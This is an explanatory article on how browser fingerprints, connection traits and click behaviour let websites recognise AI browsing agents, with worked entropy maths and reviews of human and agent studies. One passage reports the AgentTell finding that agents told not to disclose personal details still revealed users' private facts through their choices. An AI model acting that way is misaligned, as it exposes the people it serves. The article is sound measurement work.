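# Recognising AI web agents by browser fingerprinting, and the cost of noise as a defence

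## What a browser fingerprint is and what a browsing agent is

Browser fingerprinting is a way of recognising a web browser without storing anything on it. Every browser reveals properties to the sites it visits, such as its version, the screen size, the time zone, the installed fonts and the way the machine's graphics hardware draws a curve. These properties are called attributes, and their combined values make up the browser fingerprint. The survey *Browser Fingerprinting* (Laperdrix, Bielova and colleagues, 2019) traces the technique to the early web, when browsers began to send their name and version so that sites could work around their limitations. Trackers now use fingerprints to follow people, and security firms use them to detect bots.

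A browsing agent is a system that uses a language model to operate a web browser and carry out a user's task, such as booking a flight. Most agents load pages in real browsers, so they have browser fingerprints too. They also type, scroll and click in distinctive patterns, which are called behavioural fingerprints.

### One purchase at five layers

Suppose a shopper opens a shop's page in Chrome on a laptop at home, types "kettle" into the search box, narrows the results by price, opens one and puts it in the basket. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test shop around much the same steps and recorded seven agents and 56 students using it. Now suppose the shopper gives the task to an agent. A local agent runs in a browser on the shopper's own device, while a cloud agent runs on machines belonging to the agent's provider or a hosting company. Whether the visitor is the shopper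 or either kind of agent, the shop receives the evidence in the same order, beginning with the connection and ending with the clicks.

The server first receives the visitor's IP address, which it needs to send a reply. The shopper's address belongs to a home broadband provider, and a local agent uses the same address. Cloud agents' addresses vary. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites they had built for the purpose. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always connected from Cloudflare's infrastructure. The cloud version of Browser Use, an agent with an open-source core, connected from 35 networks, which fits its makers' advertising that they route traffic through household connections. A residential address is therefore weak evidence that the visitor is a person.

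The browser and server then agree on encryption in the TLS handshake. The browser first sends an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, listing the ciphers, protocol versions and extensions it supports. The contents and their order depend on the browser's encryption library, which differs between Chrome and Firefox. Analysts often use the JA4 method to condense the message into a short code. One browser can produce several codes, for example by resuming an earlier session or switching transport protocol. Fayolle and colleagues recorded three codes from Chrome operated by a person, and the same three from Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. ChatGPT Agent produced a single code that no other visitor in their data shared.

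The browser then sends HTTP headers with its request for the page. These are short lines of text about the browser and what it will accept. The best known is the User-Agent header, which gives the browser's name, version and platform, along with leftovers from older browsers (Chrome's still contains "Mozilla" and "Safari"). Another header gives the preferred language. When the software developer Simon Willison inspected the headers of a ChatGPT agent visit in August 2025, he was using Firefox on a Mac, but the headers named Chrome because they described the browser in the cloud. Some cloud agents also sign their requests cryptographically, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains to site owners.

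Once the page loads, its JavaScript can read browser attributes directly. On one test MacBook, most of the local agents that Wang and colleagues ran reported the laptop's own values, including a screen of 1440 × 900 pixels and 8 processor cores. A person using that laptop would show the same values. ChatGPT Agent reported 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 cores, an unusual number of cores for a consumer laptop. Fayolle and colleagues found the same values in a separate experiment.

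The site observes the visitor's behaviour on the page last. As the shopper moves towards the search box, the browser generates a stream of pointer positions, and typing "kettle" produces six key presses and six releases, often overlapping. All seven agents in the *FP-Agent* study moved the pointer only when clicking, with one movement event at the target followed immediately by the press and release. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with a keyboard shortcut. Claude for Chrome set the contents of the field directly, without pressing any keys, unless told to type.

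### How a drawing or a font becomes a value

A script can read some attributes, such as the time zone or screen size, with one command. Others have to be measured. For a canvas reading, the script tells the browser to draw a line of text, and perhaps a few shapes, on a surface that can be hidden from the visitor. It then reads the colour of every pixel and condenses the result into a short code called a hash. The same instructions produce slightly different pixels on different machines because the operating system, browser version, graphics card, installed fonts and edge smoothing all affect the picture. A change in one pixel gives a different hash, but the same machine with the same software will normally produce the same hash each time.

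In a 2012 experiment described by Laperdrix and colleagues, Mowery and Shacham collected 300 canvas samples and found 50 distinct renderings, but 172 of the samples had the same one. The canvas alone therefore could not distinguish more than half of the samples from one another. Researchers use entropy, in bits, to measure how far a fingerprint narrows down who a visitor could be, and call the visitors who share a fingerprint an anonymity set.

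Scripts also detect fonts by measurement. A script can have the browser set a word in a named font, with a common font as the fallback, and measure the width of the result. If the width differs from that of the fallback, the machine has the named font. Repeating this for a few dozen names gives a font list. A related measurement records how many pixels a piece of text occupies under the browser's own settings. This number was far larger for ChatGPT Agent than for most other visitors in the *FP-Agent* data, which helps identify the agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent's browser enlarges text to make it easier for the model to read on screen.

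### Fingerprints and cookies

A cookie is a string that a site sends to a browser, which stores it and returns it with later requests. The site can match the browser exactly for as long as the cookie survives. Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 255 papers on web tracking, call this stateful tracking because it depends on something the tracker has stored in the browser. Fingerprinting is stateless because the site computes a new fingerprint at each visit and compares it with its own records.

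Unlike a cookie, a fingerprint is not stored in the browser, so the user cannot delete it. A fingerprint can also be wrong, because two browsers may share one and a single browser's fingerprint may change after an update. Linking two visits, which means concluding that they come from the same source, is therefore an inference when it rests on a fingerprint.

Trackers combine cookies and fingerprints. In a practice called respawning, a tracker recognises a browser by its fingerprint after the user clears the cookies, and a script writes the old identifier back. A 2022 study cited by Vekaria and colleagues detected fingerprint-based respawning on 1,150 of the 30,000 most popular sites, which is a lower bound. Cookies are still common, although Safari and Firefox began to block or partition third-party cookies between 2018 and 2020. Nearly 90% of websites now set first-party tracking cookies.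 Fingerprints matter most when the cookie is missing, and many agents start every task with no stored cookies.

### The agent loop and the harness

An agent works in a cycle, described in Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool*. The developer's application sends the model the user's task and a list of permitted actions. The model replies with one or more requests, such as a left click at particular screen coordinates followed by a screenshot. The application carries them out in order and returns the new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting an action. Software called the harness shows the page to the model and turns its decisions into clicks and keystrokes, so the model itself never connects to the browser.

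Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, write the cycle down formally. At step t the model receives an observation sₜ and produces an action uₜ, and the page's response becomes the next observation, sₜ₊₁. With Δtₜ for the time between consecutive actions, a session of T steps leaves the trace

τ = {(sₜ, uₜ, Δtₜ)}, t = 1, …, T.

A script on the page can log the actions and the gaps between them, but it has no access to the model's plan or generated text. The gaps still carry information about both the model and the harness, since each usually includes the time the model took to respond. A harness that calls the model before every action tends to produce long pauses between actions, while one that accepts several actions in a single reply produces short bursts of actions.

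The harness also shapes the actions themselves. When Skyvern, another agent in the *FP-Agent* study, enters text, it inserts all but the last 20 characters at once, then types the rest with keystrokes ten milliseconds apart. Wang and colleagues found this rule in Skyvern's code and saw its effects on their pages. Because the rule is part of the harness, it would still apply with a different model.

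Harnesses also differ in what they show the model. Some send screenshots, and the model picks a point on the image to click. Others send page code, either the DOM (the browser's internal tree of everything on the page) or the accessibility tree (a shorter version made for screen readers that lists buttons, links and fields with their labels). *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a button below the visible part of the page. An agent that reads screenshots may have to scroll and look again before it can choose the button, whereas one that reads page code may have the button in its first observation, along with material that the page hides from human visitors. The trace can then show a series of short scrolls for the screenshot agent and a jump straight to the button for the other.

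Many current designs use both the accessibility tree and screenshots, as Anthropic's *Browser use tool* does. The design in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) supplies a fresh accessibility tree after every action and takes a screenshot only for things the tree leaves out, such as charts. The tree lets that agent fill dozens of form fields in a single action, where a person would scroll and click through them one at a time.

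### Where the browser runs

Local agents include browser extensions, such as Claude for Chrome, and whole browsers with an agent built in, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. ChatGPT Agent and Manus are cloud agents, and Browser Use comes in both forms. According to OpenAI's current guide, developers who build their own agent can connect OpenAI's models to their own browser or to one hosted by a partner company. OpenAI also offers a browser on its own machines. A site may therefore receive a connection from one company's machines, generated by a second company's harness using a third company's model.

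Where an agent runs determines how much it shares with the user's own browser and computer. An extension in the user's Chrome can have the same cookies, IP address and screen size as the user. ChatGPT Agent runs in the cloud and takes none of these from the user's computer, although Fayolle and colleagues found that it kept its own cookies between sessions. Cloud agents run in uniform environments, so the product is easy to recognise but its individual users are hard to tell apart. The reverse tends to be true of local agents.

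### Four questions behind "identify"

Claims that a site can "identify" agents may concern any of four questions, and a method that answers one can fail on the others.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), three classifiers that sort visitors into human or bot mistook between 30.0% and 39.1% of AI agents for humans. A fourth caught every agent, but only through incidental gaps such as missing scroll events, so it could fail if agents start to scroll. Even correctly detecting automation may not identify the tool behind it. Ordinary automation tools set a flag in the browser that marks it as under software control, and the flag looks the same whichever tool set it.

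Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical browser fingerprints on the *FP-Agent* team's Mac, so attributes alone could not tell them apart there. The name "Claude" can also refer to different setups, and a detection rule written for one would miss the other. Kang and colleagues tested Claude through Anthropic's computer-use interface, and every request carried the mark of "headless" Chrome, a browser running without a window. Fayolle and colleagues tested the Claude extension, whose headers gave the version of the ordinary Chrome browser it ran in.

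Identifying the product does not identify the model driving it, because many harnesses accept several models. Fayolle and colleagues also saw no significant change in the TLS code when they swapped one model for another. The agent's behaviour is more informative. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 models through the same harness and trained a classifier to identify them from their actions and timing. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false ones, ranged from 45% for the hardest model to 96% for the easiest, compared with about 7% for guessing. A classifier trained on one harness performed near chance on another. The experiment also assumed that the site already knew the visitor was automated, so it provides no evidence on whether a site can detect that.

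Recognising which agent is visiting a site is a separate problem from identifying its user or the particular running copy. If a site recognises ChatGPT Agent, that alone doesn't show which customer sent it. A site can also identify the user without detecting the agent. When a browser extension clicks on a shopper's behalf, the login cookie identifies the shopper's account but doesn't show whether a person or a program is at work.

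A site can learn a private fact about an agent's user without taking a fingerprint or recognising the product, the model or the user. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents read a private fact on one site and then did an errand on a second, under instructions not to disclose personal details. One agent learned that its user belonged to a trade union and then had to register the user for an event, either through the union or without naming any organisation. Agents that had learned this kind of fact chose the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions. Across all 20 scenarios, agents revealed the private fact through their choices in 61.1% of sessions.

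### Who has a stake

The site operator mostly needs the first two answers. A shop may welcome an agent that buys kettles but want to turn away one that copies the catalogue, and if it sells advertising or studies its customers, it needs to know which visits are human. Third-party trackers, companies whose code is embedded in other people's pages, care most about the fourth answer. At least one tracker is present on 92% of web pages, according to Vekaria and colleagues. An agent's clicks presumably make the tracker's profile of the person it works for less accurate, unless the tracker can tell the two apart.

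Agent providers want sites to admit their products. Being recognisable helps if a site trusts the provider, but hurts if the site blocks all agents. Users want their tasks done without a record of them spreading to other sites. The third question also affects users' security. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a hostile site that knows which model an agent uses can choose attacks already known to work on that model, while the agent is carrying the user's credentials.

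## Measuring how identifying a browser is

How well a fingerprint identifies a browser depends on which other browsers the site might see. French language settings, for example, are more unusual on a Texan news site than on a Parisian one. Researchers therefore measure identifiability by collecting fingerprints from many browsers and counting how many browsers share each one. The results depend heavily on which attributes they collect, whom they recruit and how large the sample is, so published figures for the share of browsers with a unique fingerprint range from a third to nine tenths.

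### Taking a census of browsers

Researchers first choose which browser attributes to measure. A useful attribute takes many values across the population and stays the same between visits. Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024) collected plugin and font lists from 8,400 people in the United States for *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* but left both out of the analysis. Chrome now returns a fixed list of plugins and Brave a random one, so plugin lists no longer provide much information about the machine.

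Researchers need one fingerprint per browser. If the data includes the same browser twice, its fingerprint wrongly appears to be shared. A visitor recorded before and after an update that changes the browser's fingerprint looks like two visitors. Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018), in *Hiding in the Crowd*, set a six-month cookie on each visitor's browser to exclude duplicates. Andriamilanto, Allard and Le Guelvouit (2020), in *Guess Who?*, measured distinctiveness using each browser's latest fingerprint at a given moment.

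The calculations start from how common each value is. If a fraction p of browsers has a value, the surprisal of that value is −log₂ p bits. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a value that one browser in eight has carries 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal across the population:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

An attribute with the same value in every browser has an entropy of zero. If all N browsers in a sample have different values, the entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ N. Researchers compare samples of different sizes using the normalised entropy, which is the measured entropy divided by this maximum and lies between 0 and 1.

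Entropy is an average, so it can hide the most identifiable browsers. Researchers also count the browsers in each anonymity set, the group that shares a fingerprint. A browser alone in its set is unique. Most studies report the share of unique browsers first, but the sizes of the other sets matter too. Two populations could each have 30% unique browsers, while the rest share fingerprints in pairs in one population and in groups of thousands in the other.

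### A worked example with eight browsers

Suppose a site has eight visitors and reads three attributes from each.

| Browser | Language | Keyboard | Screen width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | English | QWERTY | 1920 |
| B | English | QWERTY | 1920 |
| C | English | QWERTY | 1440 |
| D | English | QWERTY | 1440 |
| E | French | AZERTY | 1920 |
| F | French | AZERTY | 1440 |
| G | German | QWERTZ | 1920 |
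| H | German | QWERTZ | 1440 |

English has a surprisal of 1 bit because half the browsers use it. French and German have 2 bits each because a quarter of the browsers use each one. The entropy of the language attribute is therefore ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The keyboard attribute divides the browsers in the same way, so its entropy is also 1.5 bits. Screen width splits them into two equal groups, so its entropy is 1 bit.

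With all three attributes combined, A matches B, C matches D, and the other four browsers are unique. The fingerprints of the four matching browsers have a surprisal of 2 bits and those of the four unique browsers have 3 bits, which gives an entropy of 2.5 bits. The maximum for eight browsers is 3 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.83.

Adding the three separate entropies would give 4 bits, which is impossible with only eight browsers. The sum counts the same information twice, because anyone who knows the language already knows the keyboard. The overlap between two attributes is their mutual information:

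I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

The overlap between language and keyboard is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5 bits, and subtracting it from 4 gives the correct total of 2.5 bits. Screen width does not overlap with language in this example, so it adds its full 1 bit to the total.

Real attributes usually overlap in part. Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk*, a Google study of Chrome, found high mutual information between language and keyboard layout. They were working with thousands of possible readings, far too many to measure every combination. They instead estimated the entropy of single readings and the mutual information of selected pairs, then joined the readings into a tree T, a network of links without loops. This gives an upper bound on the joint entropy:

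H(X₁, …, Xₖ) ≤ Σ H(Xᵢ) − Σ I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over the linked pairs in T. The bound is never higher than the plain sum, since mutual information cannot be negative, but it can still be too high because it ignores overlaps outside the tree.

Adding the entropies of separate attributes can greatly overstate how identifying a browser is. The entropies of the 13 attributes that Berke and colleagues analysed add up to 33.5 bits, nominally enough to give everyone on Earth a different value, but the combined fingerprint had only 12.1 bits. The sample limits the combined figure, since 8,400 browsers can yield at most 13.0 bits, but the attributes also clearly overlap. Four of the 13 describe the graphics system, and the User-Agent string repeats the platform.

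### The main population studies

Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, ran the first large census in early 2010. His test site, Panopticlick, attracted visitors through social media and technology sites such as Slashdot and Ars Technica. He reported in *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010) that the fingerprints contained at least 18.1 bits of entropy, which meant that a browser picked at random would at best share its fingerprint with one in 286,777 others. His sample was too small to show more than 18.8 bits, so the true figure may well have been higher. Among browsers with Flash or Java, 94% were unique, and according to the EFF's summary only 1% had fingerprints that appeared more than twice.

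Laperdrix, Rudametkin and Baudry repeated the exercise with AmIUnique, another site where people could test their own browsers. They collected 17 attributes, including newer ones such as canvas drawings. Gómez-Boix and colleagues then collected the same 17 attributes from a general audience. They put their script on a weather page and a political news page of one of France's 15 most visited websites, and recorded visitors who accepted cookies. Andriamilanto and colleagues later collected 216 attributes on that same site. Berke and colleagues offered people on the research platform Prolific 60 cents to complete a short survey. Of the 12,461 people who completed it, 8,400 agreed to share their browser's attributes.

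| Study | Collected | Visitors | Fingerprints | Attributes | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley | Early 2010 | Volunteers on a test site | 470,161 | 10 | 83.6% |
| AmIUnique | 2014–15 | Volunteers on a test site | 118,934 | 17 | 89.4% |
| Gómez-Boix and colleagues | 2016–17 | Visitors to a French site | 2,067,942 | 17 | 33.6% |
| *Guess Who?* | Over six months | Visitors to the same French site | Over 4 million | 216 | 81% |
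| Berke and colleagues | December 2023 | Paid US participants | 8,400 | 13 | 60.2% |

The older percentages describe browsers that few people still use. In 2010 the plugin list had 15.4 bits of entropy and the font list had 13.9. Chrome dropped the old plugin system in 2015 and Firefox dropped it in 2017. Browser makers have also reduced the detail in the User-Agent string. Its entropy was 10.0 bits in Panopticlick and 4.6 bits in the 2023 sample, though the small size of that sample may account for part of the difference.

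Browsers are more likely to look unique in a small sample, and the French sample was 246 times larger than the one from 2023. The 2023 figure of 60.2%, the most recent, is therefore not evidence that fingerprinting has become more effective since the French study. Although it matches the 60% accuracy that the company FingerprintJS advertises for its free fingerprinting library, it is weak support for that claim for the same reason. In the 2023 data, most browsers that were not unique shared a fingerprint with only a few others. About 3,340 browsers shared some 920 fingerprints, an average of fewer than four browsers per fingerprint.

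### Why volunteers looked so distinctive

Sample size explains part of the gap between AmIUnique and the French site. Gómez-Boix and colleagues repeatedly drew samples from their French data with the same numbers of computers and mobile devices as AmIUnique. In these smaller samples, 56% of computers and 29% of mobile devices had unique fingerprints, compared with 35.7% and 18.5% in the full data. The AmIUnique figures were about 90% and 81%. Sample size therefore accounts for about 20 of the 54 percentage points in the gap for computers, and only about 10 of the 62 for mobile devices.

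Normalised entropy does not fully remove the effect of sample size either. Screen resolution had almost the same entropy in Panopticlick, AmIUnique and the French data (4.8 to 4.9 bits), but its normalised entropy ranged from 0.23 to 0.29 because the samples had different maximum possible entropies.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from self-selection. People who visit a fingerprinting test site tend to care about privacy and to have unusual computers. Linux ran on 17% of AmIUnique's desktop machines, compared with 0.9% in the French sample and 1.8% in worldwide figures from the analytics firm StatCounter. Some visitors also change their settings to see what happens, which produces fingerprints that nobody would have in ordinary use.

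Visitors' locations also affect how identifying a browser is. On the French site, 98% of visitors had the same time zone, and time zone had an entropy of 0.16 bits, compared with 3.3 in AmIUnique. Language had 2.7 bits, compared with 5.9 in AmIUnique. A tracker on sites in many countries would see more variety, so the French result probably understates how well such a tracker could identify browsers.

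Mobile devices supplied 11% of the AmIUnique fingerprints and 12% of the French ones, so the mix of phones and computers cannot explain the gap between the two studies' results. These low shares do limit how far either result applies to the whole web, since StatCounter put Android and iOS together at over half of devices in July 2017. Phones of one model share the same hardware and have few extra fonts. In the French data, about 59% of mobile fingerprints belonged to sets of more than 50 identical fingerprints, compared with 8% on computers. Unique mobile fingerprints usually had a single odd value, most often the canvas drawing, while those on computers more often had an unusual combination of fairly common values.

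The choice of attributes can raise or lower the share of unique fingerprints. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues gave every computer in their data the same plugin list, to simulate the end of plugins, the share fell from 35.7% to 16.5%. In a review of earlier work, Bacis and colleagues report that 81% of fingerprints on the same website were unique when 216 attributes were used, which is close to the result of the volunteer studies. The French paper's suggestion that fingerprinting may not work at very large scale therefore holds for its 17 attributes, but not for everything a script can read.

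A browser in a large anonymity set can become unique when a single attribute changes. Gómez-Boix and colleagues took fingerprints from sets of more than 50 and changed one value at a time, choosing replacements that occurred with the same browser and operating system. More than 85% of the computer fingerprints became unique. On mobile devices, over 80% stayed in large sets after a change to the font or plugin list, but over 60% became unique after a change to the language or time zone. For example, a French phone user who shares a fingerprint with thousands of others may no longer do so after adding Spanish to the browser's languages.

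### Differences between groups of people

None of the earlier large studies recorded participants' demographics. Berke and colleagues asked for age, gender, income, ethnicity and race, which let them compare groups within one sample. Because a small group can look distinctive merely because of its size, they drew repeated subsamples with equal numbers from each group, and accepted a difference only if it also appeared in the full data. Hispanic participants, 11% of the sample, had unique fingerprints slightly more often than others (63% against 60%), but the difference disappeared in the equal subsamples.

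The share of unique fingerprints rose steadily with age, and fingerprinting risk fell steadily as household income rose. Men had more distinctive fingerprints overall, partly because of their screens and graphics hardware, but women had more distinctive User-Agent strings, which a server receives without running any script. People aged 65 or over made up only 4% of the sample but 23% of US adults, so a more representative sample might well have shown a higher overall risk.

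Such differences can distort a census that recruits mostly one kind of person. Berke and colleagues simulated samples of 4,000 participants each, varying the share of men from none to all. The entropy of the User-Agent string fell by more than 10%, while that of one graphics attribute rose by 68%. The sample in an earlier study, which recruited through universities and security conferences, was 76.5% male. Asking for consent can also bias a sample. Women were less likely than men to share their browser data, and people who saw the data first were less likely to share it than people who did not (65.8% against 69.1%).

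A site can also learn about people in a large anonymity set, because this does not require a unique fingerprint. Participants with household incomes under $50,000 were 35% of the sample but more than 60% of those whose devices reported 2 GB of memory, even though browsers round that value to make it less identifying. A simple neural network could also weakly predict some characteristics from the 13 attributes. Given one Asian and one non-Asian participant, it assigned the Asian participant the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

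### What sites collect in practice

A census of this kind measures what browsers could reveal to a script that requests everything on its list, but most sites request less. Bacis and colleagues measured what sites actually requested, using data from millions of Chrome installations on more than 100,000 websites. They covered 5,383 possible readings, each a browser function with particular inputs. An installation reported a value only if a site had requested it, and the team limited how much any one installation could report. They also hashed the values and discarded any that fewer than 50 installations had reported.

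They then estimated the entropy of everything a site had read from a browser over four weeks. Nearly all of the 10,000 most popular websites were either far below 20 bits or far above. If values were evenly spread among a billion users, 20 bits would narrow a visitor down to a group of about 1,000. News and shopping sites collected much more than law and government sites. Among third-party frames, those on news sites collected the most, possibly because news sites depend on advertising. Entropy was also higher on sites whose scripts drew text known from fingerprinting code, which supports using high entropy as a warning sign of fingerprinting. A site may still collect a lot of information for a harmless purpose, or to prevent fraud.

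The Chrome study avoids the self-selection of visitors to a test site, but its sample is still biased because participants were logged in and had agreed to share usage data and the addresses of pages they visited. Its entropy figures are upper bounds. The study discarded the rarest values to protect users, but this also removed the values most likely to make someone unique, so it could not provide a share of unique browsers to compare with the other studies.

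### From a sample to a population

A browser that is unique among 10,000 may have many doubles among a billion. If each fingerprint i has probability pᵢ, the expected share of unique browsers in a population of n is

Ξ(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The second factor is the probability that none of the other n − 1 browsers has the same fingerprint. If all fingerprints are equally likely and the entropy is h bits, the formula becomes (1 − 2⁻ʰ)ⁿ⁻¹. With 20 bits, about 91% of browsers would be unique in a population of 100,000, 39% in one million, and less than 0.01% in ten million.

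Real fingerprints are far from equally likely. A few are very common and a great many are rare, so uniqueness falls more gradually. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, represent this with a Pitman–Yor process, which builds a population one browser at a time. Suppose the first n browsers have K different fingerprints. The next browser brings a new fingerprint with probability

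(α + dK) / (α + n).

Otherwise it joins an existing anonymity set, and larger sets are more likely to gain it. The parameter α mostly affects how readily new fingerprints appear early on, while d, between 0 and 1, controls how persistently they go on appearing. The expected share of unique browsers is then

Ξ(n) = [Γ(α + 1) / Γ(α + d)] × [Γ(n + α + d − 1) / Γ(n + α)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. In a large population this falls roughly in proportion to nᵈ⁻¹. If d is 0.5, a population 100 times larger has a tenth of the share of unique browsers. It still has ten times as many unique browsers in total.

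For forecasting, Rocher and colleagues mainly use a measure called correctness (κ). This is the probability that a tracker who knows a browser's fingerprint picks the right browser by guessing at random from its anonymity set. If the tracker guesses once for each browser, it makes one correct guess per set on average, whatever the set's size, so correctness equals the number of different fingerprints divided by the number of browsers. In the example above, it is 6/8, or 75%. The 8,400 browsers in the 2023 study had 5,973 different fingerprints, which gives 71%.

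A researcher measures correctness in samples of increasing size, fits the model's two parameters to the results, and uses the fitted model to predict correctness in a larger population. In one example from the paper, a method is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000. The model predicts about 21% among 10,000.

Rocher and colleagues tested such forecasts on 5.46 million Panopticlick records, using many selections of attributes. The typical error was 10.5 percentage points for forecasts from 1% of the records and 7.0 for forecasts from 10%. A model that used only entropy, and so assumed equally likely fingerprints, was off by 54 and 41 points respectively. This is a strong argument against the popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth. In the forecasting model, 40 bits could mean 99% correctness for the world's population or only 45%, depending on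 how many rare fingerprints there are.

The sample must also be large enough to contain some matching browsers. With the full set of Panopticlick attributes, correctness was still above 99% in a sample of about 273,000, so the curve was almost flat and there was no clear trend to extrapolate. Using all the records, Rocher and colleagues forecast that simple fingerprints would correctly identify 75% of four billion devices. This forecast is weak evidence about current browsers because it extrapolates more than 700-fold from data that come from privacy-minded volunteers and include the old plugin and font lists. The method would be more useful on a recent sample, such as the one Berke and colleagues have published.

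### What a census of agents would need

Researchers conducting an equivalent census of browsing agents would first have to decide what to count. Human studies count browsers and can use cookies to avoid counting the same one twice. This method fails for agents that start without cookies or run in identical cloud browsers. Researchers would need labels from providers or consenting users showing which product, running copy and customer was behind each visit. They could then calculate separate anonymity sets for products and users.

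The sample would also have to reflect actual use. If a laboratory runs seven agents equally often, the entropy of the agent's identity is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. On a real site, one of those agents might account for most agent visits, and the entropy would then be lower. The sample would also have to include local agents running on a wide range of users' machines. It would need human visitors too, because sites see both, and an agent's fingerprint hides it among people only if some people have the same fingerprint.

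Behaviour adds a further difficulty because typing and clicking vary between sessions, so researchers could not simply count exact matches. They would need a method that recognises similar sessions, and would have to measure its accuracy as the number of agents grows. The scaling law can be applied to such methods, but less precisely. Rocher and colleagues report a typical error of 10.2 percentage points when forecasting from a tenth of the data, compared with 5.1 for exact matching.

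The agent studies by Wang, Fayolle and their colleagues are much smaller than this. They can show differences between products, but not how many agents or users share a fingerprint in ordinary traffic. Agent providers and large hosting networks are well placed to measure that, and they could protect users by limiting data collection as the Chrome study did. It is unclear whether anyone has made such a measurement.

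## Recognising an agent from its connection and browser

A site receives evidence about a visitor in layers, starting with the connection. In 2026 two teams measured how well each layer identifies agents. Both teams sent agents to websites they had built, so they knew which agent made each visit.

### Two experiments on purpose-built sites

Fayolle and colleagues set up ten honeypot sites, which exist only to record their visitors. The sites were under a random domain name that people were unlikely to come across. Each page showed a clock, a newly generated ID and a form with three fields. Most of the agents had to submit the form and report the ID, which proved that they were using the live page.

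The team started 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026 and kept 1,383; they lost the rest to blocking, timeouts and missing records. Besides ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern, they tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, and Crawl4AI, an open-source tool that uses a language model to extract page content. For comparison, they ran three ordinary browser automation tools and three simple scrapers. The human baseline was 40 visits the researchers made themselves on the two Linux laptops that also ran the local agents.

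Kang and colleagues built a logging system called MARK and a site of seven test pages, several of them newsletter sign-up forms. They told each agent to visit the pages in order and do one short, natural thing on each. They ran six agents 30 times each: Browser Use, Skyvern, Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's agent and AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft. Three conventional web crawlers also made 30 visits each. Thirty people worked through the same pages, all on one of the researchers' laptops, which kept the participants' own addresses out of the logs. The human sample therefore records the behaviour of 30 people but the connection and headers of only one machine.

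### Scoring a value without entropy

Entropy suits a census of people's browsers, but Fayolle and colleagues had a small sample and wanted values that one tool shows consistently and other tools do not. Entropy measures only how much an attribute varies across all the visits, whichever tools produced them. ChatGPT Agent made 65 of the 1,383 visits, so an attribute that separated it perfectly from every other visitor, and did nothing else, would have an entropy of only 0.27 bits.

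The team therefore scored each value directly. For an attribute A, a value v and a tool t, they calculated how often the tool shows the value and how rarely the other tools do:

Intra(A, v, t) = P(A = v | t)

Inter(A, v, t) = 1 − P(A = v | t′ ≠ t)

The product of the two is the V-score of the value, and the sum of the V-scores over all of an attribute's values is its A-score for that tool:

V-score(A, v, t) = Intra(A, v, t) × Inter(A, v, t)

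A-score(A, t) = Σᵥ V-score(A, v, t)

ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels on every visit, and no other tool ever did, so that value has a V-score of 1 × 1 = 1. Skyvern had two TLS codes. One appeared on 52% of its connections and on about 14% of all other connections, for a V-score of 0.52 × 0.86 ≈ 0.45. The other appeared on the remaining 48% of Skyvern's connections and on no others, for a V-score of 0.48. The A-score of the TLS code for Skyvern is the sum of the two, 0.93.

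A high A-score is easy to misread. Since the probabilities of a tool's own values add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

A-score(A, t) = 1 − Σᵥ P(A = v | t) × P(A = v | t′ ≠ t).

The A-score is the probability that a random visit from the tool and a random visit from all the others show different values. A tool can score well even if it is indistinguishable from one of the others. OpenClaw's browser has a TLS A-score of 0.86, although a person's Chrome also produced every code it produced. People made only 3% of the visits, so resembling a person barely lowers an agent's score. On a real site, where people may be most of the visitors, the same resemblance would lower the score far more.

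### What the connection reveals

The IP address separates only some cloud agents from home users. A commercial reputation service classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to hosting companies. The figure was 2% for the cloud version of Browser Use and 1% for Skyvern, which connected from 34 networks and advertises household connections. The local agents used the researchers' network, so their addresses could not distinguish them from the researchers or from one another.

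The TLS handshake is harder to interpret, and some of one study's conclusions need correcting when the two studies are read together. A JA4 code starts with a readable part, followed by two hashes, one of the ciphers and one based mainly on the extensions. In the code that begins t13d1516h2, t stands for TCP, 13 for TLS version 1.3, 15 for the number of ciphers the browser offers and 16 for the number of extensions.

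Fayolle and colleagues found 21 different codes. ChatGPT Agent's code began with t13d2812h2, which indicates 28 ciphers and only 12 extensions. The researchers suggest that OpenAI chose these settings so the agent could connect to old or unusual servers.

Kang and colleagues saw the same opening on 39% of the connections from OpenAI's agent. They read the 28 as the number of extensions rather than ciphers, and concluded that the agent was using Firefox. This is probably wrong, because in the other study Firefox offered 17 ciphers and 17 extensions over TCP, and every connection with the 28-cipher code came from ChatGPT Agent, which identified itself as Chrome.

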